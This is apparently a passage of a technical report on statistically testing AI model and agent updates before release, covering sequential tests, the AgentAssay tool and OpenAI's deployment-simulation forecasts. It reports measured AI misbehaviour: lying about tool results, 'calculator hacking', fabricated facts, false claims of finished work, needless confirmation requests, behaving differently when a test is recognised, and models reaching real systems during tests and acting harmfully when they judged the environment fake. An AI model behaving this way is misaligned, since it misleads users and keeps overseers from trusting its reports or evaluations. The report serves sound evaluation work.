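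Four changes to Llama-3.1 8B that in theory should not affect its answers, such as running it on different hardware or running it again, still caused between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers to switch between right and wrong. None of the changes significantly lowered the overall score. On one benchmark, a change of hardware raised the score by half a point, so a release gate that reacts to half-point movements would sometimes react to noise.

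The test also found real losses that looked negligible. Reducing the precision of the stored attention data, which a model uses to keep track of earlier text, lowered the same model's score by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 1 in 60,000. Treating the two scores as independent would have missed this loss, as would a common rule of thumb that ignores drops below 2 points. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 39 points lower, which turned out to be a sign of a software bug.

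They also call a 0.29-point drop for a version of Llama-3.3 70B significant, but the evidence for it is less convincing. They flag a model if any of three p-values is below 5%, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. The lowest p-value for this drop was 2.5%, above the 1.7% threshold set by a strict correction for three tests.

Tests of agents will rarely achieve such precision. If an agent has a 90% success rate and its repeated runs of a task have a correlation of 0.5, two runs of the same task will have different outcomes about 9% of the time. Detecting a 0.3-percentage-point fall in the success rate would then take about 62,000 paired tasks, even if the update added no further disagreements.

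Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose result never changes. They ran the original Llama-3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions, and it always got the same result, right or wrong, on 5,604 of them. Removing these nearly halved the test, and the remaining questions still showed 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. This makes sense for compression, which mostly affects borderline answers. Dropping such questions is riskier for an agent update, because a new prompt could break a simple refund that the old version always handled correctly.

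### Checking results before the test is finished

Runs cost money, so a team that watches results arrive will be tempted to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. With an ordinary fixed-size test, stopping this way raises the false alarm rate. Suppose a team uses a two-sided test at 5%, checks it after each fifth of the runs and stops at the first significant result. If nothing has changed, the team will still find a difference 14% of the time. That rises to 19% with ten checks, and with no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is eventually certain. Stopping a non-inferiority test this way leads to more wrong releases.

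A sequential test keeps its error rates valid by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method by the statistician Stuart Pocock that sets the same stricter threshold for every check. With five planned checks, a difference must reach 2.41 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single check. Applied to results from 206 models that process images and text, the paper's framework cut testing costs by 80% with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Much of this saving comes from accepting less precision, so a smaller test of fixed size could provide most of it too.

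Pocock's method requires the team to plan the number of checks in advance, but a confidence sequence does not. It gives a range after each result, and the probability that any of these ranges misses the true value is at most 5%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the range therefore remains valid whenever the team stops.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

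Abraham Wald's test, published in 1945, allows a decision after every run. The team chooses a good success rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁, and keeps a running total that starts at zero:

- After a success, add ln(p₁ / p₀), which is negative.
- After a failure, add ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)), which is positive.

Let α be the accepted chance of rejecting a candidate whose rate is p₀, and β the accepted chance of shipping one whose rate is p₁. Testing continues until the total crosses one of two boundaries:

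- Ship when the total falls to ln(β / (1 − α)) or below.
- Reject when the total reaches ln((1 − β) / α) or above.

In the refund agent example, p₀ is 0.90 and p₁ is 0.87, and the retailer accepts a 5% chance of shipping a bad candidate and a 20% chance of rejecting a good one. Each success lowers the total by 0.034 and each failure raises it by 0.262, so one failure cancels nearly eight successes. The retailer ships the candidate if the total falls to −2.77 and rejects it if the total rises to 1.56. If the candidate has failed 20 times after 200 runs, the total is −0.86 and testing continues. The retailer would have shipped it by then with 13 or fewer failures, or rejected it with 29 or more.

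On average, the test takes about 450 runs if the candidate's success rate is 90% and 290 if it is 87%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 720. These figures are lower than the earlier 1,240 partly because they assume the incumbent's 90% success rate is known. The retailer can make that assumption only if its test tasks are as difficult as live sessions.

No other test with the same two error rates needs fewer runs on average when the true rate is p₀ or p₁. But *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation cheaper, notes that the savings from stopping early depend on how hard the decision is. If the refund agent's true rate is 88.5%, halfway between p₀ and p₁, the average rises to about 480 runs, and an individual test can need far more.

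Wald's test doesn't help much with wrong payments. If the retailer sets the unacceptable rate at 1 in 10,000 and the good rate at 1 in 100,000, with the same error rates as before, it can't ship until it has seen about 30,800 clean runs. Checking more often barely changes the number of clean runs needed to rule out a rare harm, so early stopping would mainly help the retailer reject a dangerous candidate sooner.

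### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a March preprint by a single independent researcher, describes an open-source tool that combines several of these methods to test agent updates. It proposes three verdicts instead of two. The verdict is pass if the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate lies entirely above a chosen threshold, fail if it lies entirely below, and inconclusive otherwise. For example, with a threshold of 85% and a measured success rate of 90%, the verdict is inconclusive after 100 runs and pass after 200.

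The third verdict, inconclusive, is the most useful part of the design because it prevents a team from counting a lack of evidence as a pass. Inconclusive results go to a person for review. When comparing two versions, the tool gives a pass only if it finds no significant drop and the test had enough power to detect a drop of a stated size. This avoids the worst form of mistaking "no significant difference" for no difference.

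The rule for a fail detects real drops less often than Bhardwaj claims. It requires a statistically significant drop at least as large as the stated size. When the true drop is exactly that size, the measured drop will be smaller about half the time by chance. The tool would therefore return a fail only about half the time, not the claimed 90%, and many of the remaining cases would be inconclusive.

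Some printed figures also do not follow from the paper's formulas. One example tests whether an agent has fallen from 90% to 80% success, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. It says a fixed test needs 109 runs, but the formula gives about 190. For a sequential test of an agent that has fallen to 80%, it says the average is 34 runs, but the formula gives about 54. The formula behind the 190 is also meant for comparing two versions, while the example tests one version against a threshold. A fixed test against a threshold needs about 100 runs, so the sequential test would save roughly half of them, not the 69% in the example.

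The experiments consisted of 7,605 runs of five models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, and cost $227. Sequential testing needed 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by a fixed test. But the agents succeeded in every run of this comparison, and a sequential test always stops early when nothing fails. With the settings in the example above, 20 successes in a row are enough to end the test, while an agent with a 90% success rate would need about 54 runs on average. The runs were also short, averaging from 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so they are weak evidence about agents that work through many steps.

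Bhardwaj also claims that the paper's full system cuts testing costs by 100% by analysing stored trajectories. A retailer can't use this to check whether a new candidate is worse, because a candidate that has never run has no trajectories to analyse. Bhardwaj acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper and suggests reusing the incumbent's stored results, which would halve the number of new runs. But if the model's provider or a connected service has changed something since the incumbent's runs, the retailer could wrongly blame the candidate for the difference.

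### Whether different behaviour is worse behaviour

AgentAssay's other proposal is the behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers that summarises a trajectory. It covers which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. To compare two versions, the tool uses Hotelling's T² test, which extends the familiar t-test to several measurements at once. If f₁ and f₂ are the average fingerprints from n₁ and n₂ runs, and S is the matrix of variances and covariances within each version, then:

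T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (f₁ − f₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f₁ − f₂)

A large value means the versions behave differently on average, after allowing for how much each measurement normally varies. Each run provides 14 measurements instead of a single pass-or-fail result, so the test can detect some changes with far fewer runs.

Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power where pass-or-fail testing had none. However, the experiments included no deliberately worsened agents, since those tests were still in preparation, and the success rate never fell. The 86% therefore cannot be the chance of catching a regression. If nothing had changed between the compared runs, it would be a false-alarm rate.

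Even a reliable fingerprint test couldn't show whether the new version is worse, because T² measures the size of a change but not its direction. A refund agent that starts checking the customer's identity before every payment will use more tools and take more steps, but it is safer. An agent that begins to confuse customers with the same surname may pay the wrong person while its fingerprint hardly changes, because it still calls the same tools in the same order and writes equally long messages.

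Kübler and colleagues' tests of compressed models show the same problem with simpler data. Two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B changed the result on nearly the same share of questions, 8.7% and 9.0%. One had no measurable loss of accuracy, while the other lost 0.79 points. A gate based on how many results changed would have treated them alike.

Some parts of a fingerprint have a better and a worse direction. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that some successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent, solved fewer tasks or used resources less efficiently even though they passed the project's functional tests. The project had no automated checks on how many tasks the agent solved, how many tokens it used or how many tools it called. A team can set a one-sided limit on each of these, such as no more than a 10% rise in cost per session. A change in the rest of the fingerprint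 is a better reason to read some trajectories than to block a release.

### Many checks at once

A real gate will check more than one measure. The retailer may want to test success, cost, speed and politeness, both overall and for several kinds of request. If it runs 20 independent difference tests at 5% and blocks the candidate if any shows harm, it will block an unchanged agent 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

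The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. Holm's method, which AgentAssay uses, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on until one misses its threshold. Both methods reduce false alarms but make real harm harder to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the corrected "no detected harm" rule released 93% of bad candidates when only the one harmful group of tasks was tested, and 99.7% when 31 healthy groups were added.

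Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if the candidate has to pass all of them. If the candidate is worse on partial refunds than the margin allows, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of being released, however many other tests there are. In the simulation with 32 groups, the exact non-inferiority rule released the harmful candidate 2.6% of the time.

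Adding tests blocks more good candidates. If a candidate as good as the current version has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is about 1%. Raising that to 80% requires about 99% power in each test, which increases the runs needed for a 3-point margin from 1,240 to about 3,150 of each version. If the tests are 20 measurements of the same runs, with similar failure rates, the total cost is about $3,150. If they cover 20 kinds of request, each kind needs its own set of runs, and the total is about $63,000. The retailer would do better to reserve strict tests for a few kinds of request where a regression would do serious damage.

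*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify compares product versions on live users. Spotify separates success metrics, which a change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not worsen by more than a set margin. A change needs to improve only one of several success metrics, so those tests need a stricter significance level. It must pass every guardrail, so the guardrail tests keep the ordinary 5% level but need more power. For the refund agent, the share of claims resolved without staff could be a success metric, with cost and complaints as guardrails.

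An overall score can also reveal a regression too slight to show up in any one group. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all disagreements works best when an update makes everything slightly worse, while using the largest standardised drop works best when only one benchmark gets worse. Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the separate p-values, does reasonably well in both cases.

Testing more candidates, like making more checks, raises the chance of releasing a harmful one. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on fresh simulated data and released any that passed an ordinary 5% test, they released at least one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates cut this to 3%. Choosing one candidate using development tasks, then testing only that one on new tasks, also addresses the problem and needs less testing.

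Small permitted losses can also add up over successive updates. A candidate that is 1 point worse than the incumbent would pass the 1,240-run test with a 3-point margin about half the time, and the next candidate would then be compared with this weaker version. After six such updates, the refund agent's success rate would have fallen from 90% to 84%, even though every release had passed its test. The retailer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version or a fixed minimum success rate.

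## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A team that has records of real conversations can use them instead of test tasks. In this method, called deployment simulation, the candidate generates new responses to the recorded conversations, and the team counts the failures to forecast how often they will occur after release. OpenAI has published the fullest test of the method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real traffic.

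### The five steps

1. Sample the conversations. The team picks user messages at random from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which is called the prefix, and deletes everything after it.
2. Regenerate the reply. The candidate writes the next response to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Look for new misbehaviour. An automated audit searches the replies for problems that the team has not yet defined.
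4. Freeze the graders and the forecasts. The team adds any new problem to its list and fixes a grading prompt for each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind.
5. Compare with reality. After release, the team runs the same graders on the candidate's real traffic.

Because the sample is random, the team doesn't have to convert a test score into a live failure rate. But the forecast is per reply, and a release limit may be per session. If a refund session contains eight replies, the retailer's limit of 1 wrong payment in 10,000 sessions equals 1 in 80,000 replies.

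### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded the replies.

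The researchers compared the forecasts with two methods that required less work. The simpler one assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic, so the researchers had to convert them to live rates. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line between the logarithms of the test score and the live rate for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. A line fitted to only three points is unreliable. For example, GPT-5.4 made no errors on the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

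To score a forecast p against K flagged replies out of N, they used the binomial log loss:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower loss is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest loss on average. The researchers averaged the difference in loss between two methods across categories. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so they recalculated the average for every possible combination of positive and negative signs on those differences. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the real result does.

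The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main GPT-5.4 results come from this second set. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning that they were revised after the release.

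Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered analysis. A programming error had weakened the hard-prompt baseline. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous version's rates look like a worse guide than they were. Correcting both hurt their own method:

| Analysis | p-value against the previous version's rates | p-value against hard prompts |
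|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, corrected after outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never significantly beat the previous version's rates. The p-value for its final advantage over hard prompts is just below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the results, so they say it should not count as confirmation. The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either baseline.

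### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three updates and nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so for 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

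Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. That is fair, because a test with no failures can't show a change in either direction. In the other categories, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times out of 10, so the simulation's advantage there is only two cases. Nine of the 13 changes also came from updates that the researchers studied only after the fact.

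For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, not much better than tossing a coin. A retailer could reasonably act on a large predicted change but would learn very little from a small one.

### Predicting the rates

Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, which covered 20 behaviours in each of three releases. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 if the real rate were 10. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

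These figures are less impressive than they look, because any forecast that gets the broad order of the rates right will have a high correlation. The rates in GPT-5.4's traffic ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, and a behaviour that is common in one version is usually common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

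The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
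| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change in the rate would have given an estimate too low by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much people can rely on the method in its current form.

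The simulation had a lower loss than the previous version's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have had the lower average if fabricated facts were excluded, but a much higher one if lying about tools, where it did best, were excluded. The measurements of fabricated facts may also be unreliable. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false flags in this category (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026), and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the category's grader is known to be less precise. The results therefore don't clearly favour either the simulation or the previous rates overall.

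Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. But a team can't know which behaviours changed until after the release. The assumption of no change is also bound to predict poorly for behaviours chosen because their rates changed.

Although the simulation only drew with a forecast of no change, it can still be useful for a release gate, because a forecast of no change can never warn of a regression. Seven behaviours became at least 1.5 times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. The simulation's forecast was higher than GPT-5.2's live rate for four of them, but it predicted a rise of at least 50% only for lying about tools. A retailer that blocked updates on predicted rises that large would therefore have caught one of the seven.

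### Environment errors and changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because users' conversations have changed since the team recorded them. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to conversations from its own deployment. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ live rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ live rate)

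All the rates are for GPT-5.4. The first ratio compares two simulations in the same environment, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares a simulation with reality on the same kind of traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out. If changed traffic doubles the predicted rate and an unrealistic search tool halves it, the forecast will look perfect despite both errors.

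The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. They expect further improvements to come more easily from the environment than from predicting how users will change.

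Traffic also varied within each deployment. For a typical behaviour, the rate changed more from week to week under one version than from one version to the next, although the largest changes came between versions. OpenAI sometimes edited the model's instructions during a deployment, so traffic may not explain all of the week-to-week changes. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from long periods, but now think the most recent ones may be a better choice.

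A team can cancel out some of the environment error by replaying the conversations with the incumbent too:

adjusted forecast = incumbent's live rate × (candidate's simulated rate ÷ incumbent's simulated rate)

For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's live rate was 56.0, about 1.49 times its simulated rate. Multiplying GPT-5.4's simulated rate by the same factor gives an adjusted forecast of about 54, which is much closer to its real rate of 63.4. The adjustment can also make a forecast worse. For non-violent wrongdoing, it lowers the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the real rate was 11.4. The adjustment works only if the simulated environment distorts both versions' behaviour by about the same factor, which is doubtful when the update changes how the model uses tools.

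### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit found it in a simulated deployment of that model, so they conclude that the audit would have revealed it before release. But the test was retrospective and covered one fairly common problem, and they call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

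For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. A problem at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there were up to ten such problems, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than 10 times would be at most 5%.

The audit of real traffic found nothing new, as predicted. The conclusion depends on the audit always detecting a problem that appears at least 10 times. One past success does not prove that it will, especially for misbehaviour that looks like an ordinary mistake.

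### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Models can often recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would with customers. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read records of its own work and say whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. The tests included coding tasks, mathematics competitions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. The share was 5.4% for real traffic and 5.1% for replayed conversations.

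The traditional tests had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that real traffic scored slightly higher than the replays because tool errors make a model suspect it is being tested, and the simulation produced fewer of them.

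A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of runs in tests of deception and cheating. It stated that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of those test runs. On all three measures, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

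This is good evidence that replay reduces evaluation awareness in chat, but it does not explain why the simulation predicted changes better than the hard prompts did, because those prompts also came from real conversations. A more likely reason is that the hard prompts were chosen for their difficulty, while the simulation used a random sample.

Newer models may be more likely to recognise that they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, in which Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra received 57% fewer, so awareness in the written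 reasoning does not explain its better result. But the card reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so some awareness may have gone undetected.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

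Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders had used to detect dishonesty. When the reasoning was hidden, the average error on the dishonesty categories was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The retailer using the refund agent would face the same restriction if the agent ran on a commercial model.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its live rate, although the conversations predate that model.

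For six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. A retailer can't expect to learn from such data how often an agent will mishandle a refund. Its own records, even those from human staff, are a more promising source.

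Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For 11 of the models, they compared their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something general about a model's safety, but Sheahan and Carroll note that common faults, such as false statements, could also be driving Petri's scores. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious harm. Their judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, and the second judge they used as a check was also from OpenAI.

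### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI began publishing estimates of this kind before the study appeared. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, it called the method experimental and said it had significant biases. OpenAI also said the figures cover what the model writes before other safety systems act, so users should see fewer violations than forecast.

In the GPT-5.6 card of July, OpenAI adopted the comparison between two simulations. Replaying GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while unsafe responses on mental health would fall by about 40% and false claims of completed work by about 30%. The replay found no calculator hacking. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk, and released the model.

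The company called a change significant if its p-value was below 10%, and did not correct for testing many behaviours. That standard may be acceptable for deciding what to investigate, but it would be too loose for automatically blocking a release.

OpenAI checked the simulation by using it to reproduce GPT-5.5's live rates from GPT-5.5's own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the environment but not the forecast, since the simulated and live rates came from the same model and conversations. OpenAI could not fairly check its published GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic because it had since changed the simulation. To learn how far to trust its forecasts, a team has to keep a copy of the simulation and graders that produced them until the real results are in.

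In its safety and alignment chapters, the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, applies deployment simulation only to internal coding work. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the best-documented case where OpenAI made forecasts for chat and later checked them against real use.

### What a replay can miss

All of these results come from OpenAI, which invented the method. OpenAI also chose the behaviours, supplied the graders and ran the comparison on private data, so an outside group can't repeat the main study. The researchers did publish a failed hypothesis and corrections that weakened their results, which makes the numbers more credible. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates customer conversations before release to find faults. It doesn't independently test OpenAI's method, because Nubank bases deployment decisions on live results and does not aim to reproduce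 live traffic perfectly.

The comparison also checks the forecast against the rate of replies flagged by graders, not the true rate of misbehaviour. If a grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are wrong. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good replies adds about 10 flags per 100,000, which would be most of the 13.7 per 100,000 measured for violent content in GPT-5.4.

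The sample left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and traffic from programmers and coding agents. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want help with something harmful may well avoid leaving a record, so the measured rates may not apply to them. A retailer that removes disputed refunds from its records for privacy reasons would create a similar gap, probably in the sessions where mistakes are most likely.

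Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new ability. The researchers found that changes in traffic between GPT-5 versions caused only modest forecasting errors, but they warn against assuming the same after a large change in a model's abilities. If an update lets the refund agent issue refunds to gift cards for the first time, last month's sessions will contain no such requests.

OpenAI also does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The refund agent's limit of 1 in 80,000 replies is just above that floor. An agent at the limit would make 2 or 3 wrong payments in 200,000 randomly chosen replies. The retailer would do better to select the point in each session where the incumbent was about to issue a refund. An agent at the limit would then make about 20 wrong payments in a month's 200,000 sessions, provided that the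 mistakes happen at that point.

That condition is serious because the simulation regenerates only one response, and the incumbent handled everything before it. If the incumbent has already found the right customer's record, the candidate starts from that record too, even if it would have opened the wrong one on its own. The replay also ends before the customer can answer or an early mistake can lead to others. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but those forecasts were for chat. To test the refund agent from the first message to the payment, the retailer has to let the candidate make its own tool calls. Doing that without moving real money requires simulated tools, which OpenAI has tried with coding agents.

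## Simulating tools and users before an agent goes live

When a candidate calls a tool, its next step depends on what the tool returns. A recording of the incumbent can supply that result only if the incumbent made the same call. If the incumbent found an order by its number and the candidate searches by the customer's email address, the recording doesn't contain the result, and the test must get it from another source.

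The live system could provide one, but an untested candidate might then cause the harm that the test should measure. Even a perfect version of the refund agent would pay thousands of people twice if it worked through 30,000 recorded sessions on the live payment service, because those customers have already received their refunds.

Tests can also reach live systems by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. The prompts told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. When it later recreated such a test with simulated systems, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had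 concluded that part of their environment was fake.

The retailer should therefore give its test agent credentials that the live payment service rejects, rather than rely on telling the agent that it is in a test. The retailer also needs a realistic substitute for the live system, since an agent may behave differently in an environment that looks fake. A retailer with one order database and one payment service can copy both. If an agent uses many outside services, copying them all is impractical, so a second language model can make up the results for those that aren't copied.

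### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues, who forecast ChatGPT's behaviour by regenerating single replies, tried this approach with coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use. One run of such an agent can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and network services. The researchers used about 120,000 trajectories from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 answered its tool calls with four aids:

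- The original trajectory. If the candidate repeats a call, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. It can also reproduce service failures, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. This aid becomes less useful as the candidate departs from the incumbent's path.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. Commands that need nothing from outside the container can run for real.
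- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so the simulator can see what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

For the refund agent, the equivalent of the second aid is a copy of the order database as it was when each session began. Read-only access to today's database would work poorly because it would show that the customer had already received the refund, and the candidate would correctly refuse to pay it again.

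To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a conversation and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and their benefits added up.

The result shows that a simulator can produce tool results that look right to a language model, but not that its forecasts will be accurate. Suppose a simulator were perfect in 99% of runs and obviously wrong in the other 1%. The judge would have to guess in the perfect runs and would always choose correctly in the rest, so it would mistake the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, the same rate as in OpenAI's test. The refund agent's most dangerous sessions, in which two customers have accounts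 that are easy to confuse, could all be in that 1%.

The judge and the simulator also ran on the same model, so the judge may miss unrealistic tool output that the simulator produces. A candidate may still detect it, especially if newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are better at recognising tests.

Some more direct evidence about failure rates comes from having GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations using simulated tools. Its rates of various kinds of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. But as with chat, replaying the same model tests the simulated environment and doesn't show whether forecasts for a new model are accurate. Williams and colleagues also published forecasts of GPT-5.5's behaviour in coding work, but they did not compare them with what GPT-5.5 actually did.

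### Simulated customers

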